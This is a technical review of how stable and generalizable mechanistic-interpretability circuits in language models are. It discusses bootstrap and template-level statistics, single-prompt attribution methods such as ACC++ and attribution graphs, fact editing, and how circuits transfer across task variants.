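The published averages are not strictly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. The like-for-like columns average only the five model-task combinations that have results in all three rows. In these columns, bootstrap circuits overlap even less, and circuit error is nearly the same for paraphrases as for new datasets, although the published averages make it look lower for paraphrases.

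The low bootstrap figure is still puzzling because, in theory, bootstrap samples should vary about as much as fresh samples of the same size, yet the new datasets gave much more stable circuits. For the basic Llama model on IOI, the circuit error was 0.66 under bootstrap and 0.15 on new datasets. Redrawing the same prompts is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Méloux and colleagues used both a ready-made IOI dataset and a generator, so the prompts behind the two results may also differ in content or number. The figures show that circuits can change a lot between samples, but they are weak evidence that resampling disturbs a circuit more than paraphrasing does.

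The method's settings mattered as well. For the instruction-tuned Llama model on Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven configurations with the most typical of them, the median circuit, which had 28 edges. One configuration combined scores by their median instead of their sum and patched in counterfactual values instead of averages. Its circuit had 10 edges and shared only three with the median circuit, an overlap of 0.086. Part of the low overlap is due to size, since a circuit of 10 edges can't have an overlap of more than 0.36 with one of 28. The two circuits had almost the same error, 0.20 and 0.19.

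### How stable is stable enough?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers draw at least 100 bootstrap samples and call a circuit stable only if the mean overlap is above 0.8. Two circuits of equal size have an overlap of 0.8 when they share about 89% of their edges. In the published breakdown of the bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small's circuit for subject-verb agreement meets this threshold. That circuit has one edge and a mean overlap of 1.00.

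They call the threshold tentative and list several limits of their evidence. They tested only attribution patching and its variants, on three simple tasks, and computed exact scores only for GPT-2 small. Some of the instability may come from small samples or approximation errors that better methods could reduce. Their measure of overlap also counts every edge equally, so circuits with low overlap could still share a stable core and differ in their peripheral edges. GPT-2 small shows some sign of this. Across 330 Greater-Than circuits they found under varied settings, the most common edge appeared in 91.5%, while about half of the 464 edges found in at least one circuit appeared in fewer than 10%.

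Other experiments found steadier circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how four models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, represent whether something is alive. Circuits from three sets of prompts had overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0. Wu and colleagues showed that the scoring formula causes some of the instability. The usual formula multiplies a component's total change by its average slope along a path between the two prompts. They instead weighted the slope at each step by the component's change during that step. When they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and analysed each template separately, the new formula gave overlaps at least as high as the old one.

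An average can also be stable when a circuit's edges vary between samples of examples. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a method that averages directions from the parts of a circuit into vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. Between two samples in Gemma-2-2B, the edge overlap was 0.77 for the toxicity circuit and 0.58 for the sycophancy circuit. The vectors hardly changed, with cosine similarities of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy (1 means the same direction), and their effects on behaviour were also similar. This kind of stability may be more relevant to someone who wants to modify a model across many prompts. For researchers who need the edges to stay the same, *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit will not change if the dataset changes by a limited amount.

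### What the average is an average of

A researcher who studies IOI has to construct a population of prompts, whereas the education director already knows his population, the first-graders of one state. The researcher's choice of prompts affects the result.

Suppose patching head 1 lowers the logit difference by 1.0 on ABBA sentences and by 0.2 on BABA sentences, while patching head 2 lowers it by 0.5 on both. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, the average effects are 0.6 for head 1 and 0.5 for head 2. If only a quarter of the sentences are ABBA, head 1's average falls to 0.4 and head 2's stays at 0.5. A circuit limited to one head would include head 1 in the first case and head 2 in the second, even though the model and its response to each sentence are the same in both. Head 1 has the larger average effect whenever ABBA sentences make up more than 37.5% of the dataset.

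Datasets with the same name can differ much more than this. Méloux and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement on prompts of one form, "The" followed by a noun. Wu and colleagues used 30 templates for the same task, some of which put another noun between the subject and the verb ("The [noun] next to the [nouns]"). An "average effect on subject-verb agreement" estimates a different quantity in each dataset, so the two averages could differ even if neither contained any error.

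Giving every template equal weight is convenient, but it is still a choice. Lacking other information, Chattopadhyay and colleagues similarly assumed that an input was equally likely to take any value in its range. They added that anyone who knew more about the likely interventions should use that knowledge. By the same reasoning, a developer who plans to remove a component should weight prompts by how often users will send them. A researcher who only wants to know whether a component can handle both name orders has no natural weights to use, and could report the two averages.

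The distribution P also includes the counterfactual prompts. In one experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues made counterfactual inputs by adding random noise to the word embeddings. As they raised the noise strength from 0.01 to 5, the circuits changed, and the overlap between them varied most, relative to its mean, at a strength of about 0.2. They interpret the noise strength as part of the question, because small and large disturbances may affect the output through different components.

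### Sampling error and real variation

Two different things can make an average a poor guide. The sample of prompts may give the wrong mean, or the mean may be right but the effects may vary widely around it. More prompts help only with the former. If the standard deviation across independent prompts is σ, the standard error of the mean is

SE = σ/√n

If an edge's exact scores have a standard deviation of half their mean, as in GPT-2 small, the standard error is 5% of the mean with 100 independent prompts and 0.5% with 10,000. The standard deviation is still 50% of the mean, because the edge matters more on some prompts than on others. So a researcher can know the average almost perfectly and remain unsure about the effect on the next prompt, which is the case Holland warned about.

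An average effect can therefore have a narrow confidence interval even when the effects on individual prompts vary widely. A paper needs to report both the standard deviation and the standard error, because readers can't tell from an error bar alone which of the two it shows.

### Prompts that share a template

The formula for the standard error assumes independent prompts. But a thousand sentences made by putting new names into ten templates are not a thousand independent observations, because prompts with the same template tend to have similar effects. (Wu and colleagues found that they also tend to have similar circuits.)

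The same problem arises in tests of language models' abilities. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong. Treating all the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while allowing for correlations within each passage gave 1.34. On a test that asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points.

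*GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, gives a useful formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. For groups of equal size, the variance of the mean grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between effects within a template. With ten templates of 100 prompts each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, so the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. Doubling the number of prompts per template would leave the equivalent number of independent prompts at about 20, but spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 20 templates would raise it to about 39.

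A bootstrap can account for this if it resamples whole templates. The researcher draws templates at random with replacement, keeps all the prompts from each, and recomputes the average or the circuit. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples groups of related test questions the same way.

The difference can be very large. In the head 1 example, the dataset might have 500 prompts built from one ABBA template, all with an effect of 1.0, and 500 from one BABA template, all with an effect of 0.2. If we resample individual prompts, the mean stays close to 0.6, with a standard error of only 0.013. If we resample the two templates, half the time we draw both and the mean is 0.6. Otherwise we draw the same one twice and the mean is either 1.0 or 0.2. The standard error is then 0.28, which better reflects how little we can learn from two templates about all the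 others.

Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap resamples individual prompts, so it measures how stable a circuit is for the sentence forms already in the dataset. A circuit could pass the 0.8 threshold and still change with a new template. Their perfect score for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small comes from one sentence form, so it doesn't show whether the circuit is stable for others.

Resampling by template works poorly when there are few templates. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that error estimates for grouped data need about 50 groups, and IOI datasets usually have far fewer templates than that. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores and found that the standard intervals were too narrow in small samples. Even with 100 independent questions, 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Ordinary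 bootstrap intervals and intervals that allowed for groups of related questions were also too narrow. They recommend Bayesian models for grouped data, but with a single template, any estimate of the variation between templates has to come from outside the data.

Whether to resample templates depends on the claim. A researcher interested only in the 14 templates of one dataset should keep all of them and resample the prompts within each. If the templates represent the many other ways of posing the same task, the researcher should resample the templates too. *GYROval*, citing work by Abadie and colleagues, makes the general point that how the data were sampled matters, and that correlation within groups is not enough to settle the question.

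### Does an exact calculation need error bars?

One might object that all this statistical machinery belongs to medicine, since a network gives the exact effect for every prompt.

This is correct if the claim covers only the prompts that the researcher ran. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) separates two sources of uncertainty in a trial: the people outside the sample, and the outcomes that people in the sample would have had under the treatment they did not receive. A researcher can observe both outcomes for a network by rerunning it on the same prompt, so the average effect that Vig and colleagues report for their own prompts about professions has no error apart from rounding.

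But papers on circuits usually make claims about a task, which includes prompts that nobody ran. *Untangling Sample and Population Level Estimands in Bayesian Causal Computation* (2025) distinguishes the average effect in a sample from the average effect in the population. *Improved Precision in Estimating Average Treatment Effects* (2013) calls the difference between these averages the sample selection error. Computing the effect on each prompt exactly doesn't reduce this error.

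Miller treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set, and splits the variance of a model's average score into a part from the randomness of the model's answers and a part from the choice of questions. Using the probability of the right answer directly, instead of sampling an answer, removes the first part. In his example, where the probability of a correct answer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, this removes two-thirds of the variance. Rerunning the same questions cannot reduce the remaining third, because it comes from which questions were chosen.

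This answers the objection, but error bars describe the gap between sample and population only when the sample is random, and circuit researchers usually write their templates by hand. *An Evaluation of Bounding Approaches for Generalization* (2018) explains, for experiments in schools, that the sample and population averages agree only if the selection of schools is unrelated to how the effect varies, or if the effect is the same everywhere. If researchers prefer short, tidy sentences, and a head matters more in those than in ordinary text, its average effect in the dataset will be too high. Bootstrapping the templates won't reveal this, because every resample is drawn from the same tidy sentences. To detect it, a researcher has to test the head on prompts from another source, such as text that people wrote for other purposes.

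## The view that each prompt needs its own explanation

A developer who wants to know why a model gave a particular wrong answer is asking about one prompt, which is a single unit in the language of causal inference. The average effect reliably describes that unit only if the effect is the same for every unit (the constant-effect assumption), and Holland warned that the average may otherwise be irrelevant. We can test this assumption in a network by computing the effect on each prompt, and in GPT-2 small the effects differ. Given the spread that Méloux and colleagues measured, an edge's average effect would often differ from its effect on the next prompt by about half.

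There is a good argument for explaining each prompt separately. Holland wrote that causal inference is "ultimately concerned with the effects of causes on specific units", and he averaged to deal with missing data. Researchers who can rerun a network have no missing data, so they need another reason to average.

Many practical questions also concern one prompt. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) gives the examples of a medical model that advises for or against surgery and a self-driving car that takes a wrong action. The patient's doctors need to know whether this advice relied on something irrelevant, and whoever investigates the accident needs to know what went wrong that time. Learning that a component has no effect on average would help them little if it changed the answer in this case. And a doctor's question, unlike an IOI sentence, does not come from a template, so it is unclear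 which other prompts to average it with.

### Tracing one attention decision at a time

When an attention head updates a token (the destination), it computes a score for that token and every earlier one (the sources). The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head copies information from each source in proportion to its weight. On an IOI prompt, for example, some head has to give the right name a high weight when it updates the final "to".

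Gabriel Franco and colleagues developed a method, ACC++, that explains such decisions on a single prompt. They describe it in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. The score for destination d and source s is

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where x_d and x_s are the vectors at the two positions when they reach the head, and Ω is the head's query-key matrix, which training has fixed. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites Ω as a sum of simple terms, so that

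score(d, s) = Σ_k (x_d · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_s)

Each term multiplies the amount of x_d that lies along one direction, u_k, by the amount of x_s along a partner direction, v_k, and a fixed strength σ_k. The method then works as follows:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens with a high attention weight.
2. Split x_d into the outputs of the earlier components that add up to it, which are the token embedding, the attention heads and the MLPs.
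3. Split each of these outputs along the directions u_k. One component's output along one direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by how much each contributes to the attention weight. Remove them from the top of the list, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that explain the decision.
5. Do the same on the source side with the directions v_k.

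To build a whole circuit, the method starts with the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer and explains their attention decisions. It then explains the attention decisions of the heads that sent the signals, and so on until no attention decisions are left.

In GPT-2 small, head (9,9), which is head 9 in layer 9 counting from zero, has 118 components before it and 64 directions. This gives 7,552 candidates on the destination side alone, while a finished IOI circuit for this model has only 154 edges on average. The ranking uses attention weights rather than scores because a source's weight depends on its score relative to those of the other sources. A signal that raised every source's score equally would leave the weights unchanged.

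ACC++ measures how much one head's attention changes when a contribution is missing altogether. It uses one ordinary run of the model and no counterfactual prompt, so it does not measure a natural indirect effect. A signal could be essential to a head's attention and still make little difference to the answer, for example if a backup head takes over. Franco and colleagues therefore tested the effect on the output separately by ablating some of the signals on IOI prompts, and the model's performance often changed measurably.

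ACC++ can find redundant signals that patching components one at a time can miss. Suppose that either of two signals is enough to keep a head's attention on "Mary". Removing one of them changes little, but ACC++ goes on removing signals until the attention drops, so it can find both. Its main weaknesses are that Franco and colleagues set the threshold by a rule of thumb, and that the method records the signals an MLP sends but does not trace what caused the MLP to send them.

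### One head, two sets of incoming signals

Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for every IOI prompt that a model answered correctly. They compared the circuits pair by pair and clustered them by overlap, counting two edges as the same only if they also used the same direction.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, with ABBA prompts in one cluster and BABA prompts in the other. Surface wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then", made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed a larger number of small clusters that followed the wording. We therefore can't assume that prompts which share a circuit in one model also share one in another. (Clustering of this kind is also the starting point for those who would group prompts before averaging.)

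The two GPT-2 clusters share many parts. Head (9,9) copies the right name to the output in both, but the signals it receives at the final "to" are very different, with a negative cosine similarity between the typical ABBA circuit and the typical BABA circuit. In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair", and another head writes a matching signal at "to". This match makes head (9,9) attend to "Kelly". In ABBA prompts the right answer is the first of the two names, so this mechanism can't work, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel or repeated structure.

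A language model wrote these labels after seeing the texts that most strongly produced each signal, so they are suggestive at best. In a test of whether its label fitted those texts better than random ones, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed, but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

The difference between the name orders doesn't depend on the labels alone, because Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, had already found it in GPT-2 small by another method. They split the network's activity into interpretable units called features and compared one prompt of each order. The same attention heads used completely different features on the two prompts. On the BABA prompt, the model picked out "Mary" as the name that follows "and". On the ABBA prompt, it used a feature for the person or thing a text is mainly about.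 The agreement between the two methods on the role of the second position makes it more likely that the difference is in the network and not in the method.

Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by sentence template and then by language. The model used many of the same components in every language, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language.

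### Circuits for a single question

Wu and Barez stay closer to causal mediation analysis. They take one prompt and a corrupted version without the key fact or cue, and use gradients to approximate each edge's indirect effect for that pair. The highest-scoring edges form a query circuit. The scores approximate unit-level effects in the ordinary sense, without averaging over prompts.

They first had to change the measure of faithfulness, because the usual ratio, (m − b′)/(b − b′), is unreliable for single prompts. They tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and scored each answer by the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one marketing question, the full model scored −0.04, the corrupted prompt −0.16 and a circuit 0.10. The ratio is above 2, although the circuit favours the right option and the model does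 not. On another question, the model did better on the corrupted prompt than on the original. Wu and Barez instead use

NDF = 1 − min(|b − m| / |b − b′|, 1)

which stands for normalized deviation faithfulness. It is 1 if the circuit's score equals the model's, falls as the two move apart in either direction, and never goes below 0. The circuit in the marketing example gets 0.

Wu and Barez's next result poses a problem for the view that each prompt needs its own explanation. In GPT-2 small on IOI, circuits of 1,000 edges built from a single prompt's scores recovered less than half of the model's performance on that prompt. A circuit of the same size built from averaged scores recovered about 65% of performance on the whole dataset. The comparison is not quite fair, because in the dataset figure, prompts on which a circuit overshoots offset those on which it falls short. But Wu and Barez accept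 that single-prompt scoring does worse. They attribute this to noise in the gradient approximation and to scoring edges one at a time, which ignores how they act in combination. Averaging reduces the scores of edges that happen to look important on only a few prompts. So even someone who cares about one prompt may have reason to average when the scores are approximate.

Paraphrasing a question helped when Wu and Barez treated each paraphrase as another attempt at finding a circuit, but not when they averaged over the question and its paraphrases. For each MMLU question, they had the language model GPT-4o write nine paraphrases. They built a circuit from each paraphrase and one from the original, ran all ten on the original question, and kept the circuit with the highest NDF. With this best-of-N method, a circuit with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the Llama model's connections, reached an average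 NDF of 0.6 on MMLU. Single-prompt scoring without paraphrases needed about 200,000 edges to do as well.

The figure of 0.6 is the best result from ten tries, selected and reported using the same measure. It shows that a small circuit can come close to the model's score on a question, but not that the model uses this circuit to answer. With only one number to match, a circuit could succeed by luck. For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared the circuits from the prompt and its substitutes with the circuit from averaged scores. Each circuit had 500 edges, and 66 edges appeared in all of them. Random choices from more than 32,000 edges would almost never produce that much overlap, so luck is not the whole explanation, although the shared edges make up only 13% of each circuit.

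### Attribution graphs

The best-known explanations of single prompts come from the AI company Anthropic. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs from features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.

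The transcoder is an imperfect substitute. When it replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it for that prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and token, and freeze the attention weights and some scaling factors at their values in the original run. The corrected network gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt. It is also simple enough that the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier ones:

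contribution of feature s to feature t = a_s × w_st

Here a_s is how active feature s is on the prompt, and w_st is the total strength of the direct paths from s to t. The attribution graph has features as its nodes and these contributions as its edges. A complete graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth.

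These contributions, like the signals in ACC++, are not natural indirect effects. They come from one prompt without a counterfactual, and they describe a substitute model that might compute the right output differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph showed one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. They then suppressed the Texas features and switched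 on California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The broader tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the corrected substitute and in the real model. The results were similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew over the following layers, so a graph is more reliable about nearby steps than about long chains.

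Attribution graphs freeze attention, so they can't explain why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the options. The graph traced the answer "B" back to features that mark the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. ACC++, by contrast, explains attention but not the MLPs. IOI depends on attending to the right name, so an attribution graph would probably miss much of what ACC++ finds there.

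### Does the explanation hold for other prompts?

An explanation of one prompt may not apply to the next. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own analysis and call it a trade-off between detail and generality. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. Their cases are also selected, because attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

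An explanation of one failure doesn't have to cover other prompts if the goal is only to find out what caused that failure, as in an accident investigation. But a developer who wants to fix the cause also needs to know which other prompts it affects, and she can't learn that from one prompt.

Single-prompt explanations sometimes generalise. For "36+59=", an attribution graph showed one path that used the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5 to work out the last digit, and others that estimated the size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues then ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and examined the features active on at least ten of them. They found the same arrangement, with similar features for other pairs of digits. Best-of-N also depends on some generality, since it often explains a prompt with a circuit found on a different one. In the IOI experiments, the nine "paraphrases" were other IOI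 prompts.

In other cases, single-prompt graphs can make a model's behaviour look more varied than it is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that each feature was active on only some of them. Larger transcoders produced narrower features. Two graphs could therefore share no features partly because the transcoder had split one concept into several features.

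Ameisen and colleagues also tried to infer general mechanisms from the weights between features, without reference to any prompt. Many of the strongest connections link features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. To filter these out, the researchers weighted each connection by how often and how strongly its two features are active together in a large body of text. This weighting is an average over a distribution of prompts, so it raises the same questions about which prompts to include.

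### Compared with what?

A single-prompt effect, like any other effect, depends on the alternative chosen for comparison. For example, a query circuit for a medical question might change if the corrupted prompt omitted the patient's age instead of a symptom, even though the original question and the model's answer stayed the same.

ACC++ and attribution graphs do not use a counterfactual prompt, but they still need a comparison. ACC++ compares a signal with its absence, and both methods start from an output the researcher selects, such as the logit of one answer. Leaving out the counterfactual prompt can also hide part of the mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so they do not appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found these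 features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

The need to choose a contrast prompt is a weaker objection to single-prompt explanations than it seems, because averages depend on the same choice and a question about one answer often implies a contrast. For example, a doctor who asks why the model recommended surgery for a patient with a normal scan may want to know whether it would have done so without the note about earlier pain. That question specifies two prompts, one with the note and one without it. If the question is only "why did it say this?", the researcher can report the effects for several contrasts separately.

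### Tracing a fact and editing it

If the effects on one prompt show where a network stores a fact, they should also show where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added noise to the subject of the sentence, restored the original values in a few neighbouring MLP layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. They then edited one layer's weights to replace the fact with a false one, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden, and repeated this for different layers.

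Earlier work had compared averages, finding that tracing effects were largest in fairly early layers and that editing those layers worked well. When Hase and colleagues compared tracing effects with edit success fact by fact, the connection disappeared. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer usually edited, and near zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding each fact's own tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

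One reason is that the edits nearly always worked. Average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. This can't be the full explanation, because with other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Someone who wanted to edit a fact did better to choose an early-to-middle layer every time than to use the tracing results for that fact.

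Hase and colleagues argued that tracing shows where information about a fact is present during a run, while editing depends on where a change can best override that information. They did not conclude that the tracing results were wrong. Later layers build on earlier ones, so an edit in one layer may override what another contributes. Tracing also replaces some values in only one run, while an edit changes the weights for every later run.

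Later research has also examined the link between explanation and control. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) considers the reverse question of whether a successful edit is evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. Wu and Barez found a case in which a better single-prompt explanation did lead to a better intervention. They took sentences on which GPT-2 small strongly preferred the stereotypical pronoun, built ten circuits for each, and switched off the gender-related features in the most and least faithful ones. On average, the bias fell by 0.81 logits with the most faithful circuit and by 0.23 with the least faithful. The reduction per feature was also larger with the most faithful circuits, so the number of gender features does not fully explain the difference.

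This intervention changed values during a run, as tracing does, and not the weights, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result about editing. The benefit was also small in absolute terms. Even the most faithful circuits reduced the average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" by only 0.06, from 0.54.

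## The view that prompts should be grouped before averaging

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* reports that in GPT-2 small, the circuit for an IOI prompt depends on the order of the two names but hardly at all on the rest of the wording. Explaining each prompt separately would therefore produce thousands of near-identical explanations, while averaging over all prompts would mix two different patterns. A middle view is that we should average effects only over prompts that the model handles in the same way.

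### Averages within groups

If we sort pairs of prompts into groups, the conditional average effect of an edge e in group g is its mean score over the pairs in that group:

S_g(e) = E[S(e, x, x′) | (x, x′) is in group g]

The overall average is the sum of the group averages, each weighted by the group's share of the prompts, p_g:

S(e) = Σ_g p_g S_g(e)

Medical researchers do the same when they report a drug's average effect separately for older and younger patients.

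Group averages don't depend on the mix of prompts in the dataset. For head 1 in the earlier example, the average drop in the logit difference is 1.0 on ABBA sentences and 0.2 on BABA sentences, whatever share of the dataset each type makes up.

The benefit of a grouping depends on how much of the variation it captures. The total variance of the effects has two parts:

total variance = Σ_g p_g (S_g − S)² + Σ_g p_g V_g

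The first sum is the variance between groups, and the second is the average variance within them, where V_g is the variance of the effects in group g.

Suppose half the prompts are ABBA, and the effects within each name order have a standard deviation of 0.2, or a variance of 0.04. Each group average is 0.4 away from the overall average of 0.6, so the variance between the groups is 0.16 and the total variance is 0.20. The table compares this grouping with three others, assuming that a sentence's first word is unrelated to both the effect and the name order.

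| Grouping | Group averages | Variance between groups | Variance within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts together | 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 |
| By first word | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 |
| By name order | 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Each prompt alone | One per prompt | 0.20 | 0 |

Name order accounts for 80% of the variance. If we predict the effect on a new prompt from the overall average, our typical error is about 0.45, but it is only 0.2 if we use the average for prompts with the same name order. The two extremes of grouping are averaging over all prompts, which uses one group, and explaining each prompt separately, which uses as many groups as there are prompts.

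Holland's check of the constant-effect assumption compares average effects across subpopulations. It would detect this difference if the researcher grouped the prompts by name order. If she grouped them by first word, both averages would be 0.6, and she might wrongly conclude that the effect was constant.

We can group a network's prompts by their wording or by their measured effects, whereas doctors have to group patients by traits such as age.

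### Grouping by template

Prompts are easy to group by template, since the researcher usually knows which template produced each one. To test whether the template matters, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts per task, written in different templates, and scored every edge separately on each prompt. They then built a circuit for each prompt, using a size at which the circuits' faithfulness differed from 1 by less than 0.2 on average, and measured the edge overlap between every pair of circuits.

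For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped heavily within each group and hardly at all between the groups. Wu and colleagues report that circuits also depended on the template in the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, and in Pythia-160M. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small are weaker evidence because they missed the faithfulness target even with 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the network.

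A circuit found on one template can even reverse the model's preference on another. Wu and colleagues compared the circuits for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", which had an overlap of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model favoured the right verb form by 12 percentage points, but the first prompt's circuit favoured the wrong form by 22 points. The second prompt's circuit did much less damage on the first prompt, where it reduced the preference for the right form from 35 points to 26.

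People can express a task in more ways than anyone can test. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, and that an intervention that works on the tested templates may fail on a new one. The warning about new templates is well supported, but a few circuits might still cover most sentences, since the 30 agreement templates in GPT-2 small produced only two groups. A new template could reveal a third group.

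Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, instead of relying on human judgement. They acknowledge that there is no principled way yet to tell which templates will engage the same circuit.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether training a model to keep most of its weights at zero would make it use one circuit for all templates. Earlier research had found that circuits become smaller with this training, which could happen because the model merges the circuits for different templates. The available sparse models were trained on code, so the team used two programming tasks: closing a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark, and continuing a line after "else" or "elif".

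In the models with sparse weights, the average overlap between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on the first task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the second as the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose too, so the sparser models may simply reuse the same components for every task. The sparse models also had no more overlap between templates than ordinary models of similar quality. The sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights had overlaps of 0.31 and 0.39 on the two tasks, while the ordinary model with the closest test loss had 0.37 and 0.39.

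### Stable averages over different circuits

Wu and colleagues built a circuit for each prompt, whereas Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over a whole dataset before building one. This may explain why Wu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the average overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found when they paraphrased prompts.

Suppose a model uses circuit A on half of the prompts and circuit B on the other half, and the two circuits are the same size and share no edges. Two prompts chosen at random have the same circuit half of the time, so the average overlap between single-prompt circuits is 0.5. But in two large datasets with this mix, the edges of A and B will all have high average scores, so a dataset circuit large enough to include them all will be nearly the same for both. A stable dataset circuit therefore doesn't show that the model handles every prompt in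 the same way.

The two papers also differ in the tasks behind their results. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, where Wu and colleagues found the clearest split. On the tasks they did paraphrase, average overlap ranged from 0.64 for Greater-Than in the basic Llama model to 0.89 for IOI in GPT-2 small.

### Does a circuit work on other versions of the task?

Overlap only compares lists of edges. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task reproduces the model's behaviour on another. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and left out tasks that a model performed badly.

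The four tasks were IOI, addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of words) and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt might place a key in box D and a rose in box C, then end with "Box D contains the", which the model should complete with "key". Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of these tasks and paired those that differed in one respect, such as the number of people, the phrasing, or the use of letters instead of names.

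For each variant, they found a circuit with 5% of the model's edges from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. To test the circuit from variant i on variant j, they compared it with j's own circuit:

shortfall = faithfulness of j's circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j

The transfer counted as a failure if the shortfall was larger than a noise floor estimated by resampling the test prompts. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points of faithfulness. The table shows the results for all 136 pairs.

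| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. Of the 136 pairs, 101 came from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Sequence-completion circuits always transferred, so a change in the prompts doesn't always require a new circuit.

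One set of entity-binding variants listed eight objects in eight boxes and differed only in which object the prompt asked about. In Qwen, the circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object, compared with 0.93 for the eighth object's own circuit. (Rai and colleagues write that the first-object circuit fell from 0.93 to 0.27, but their detailed results give it 0.80 on its own prompts.) The eighth-object circuit scored 1.22 on prompts about the first object, so the pair counts as a one-way transfer.

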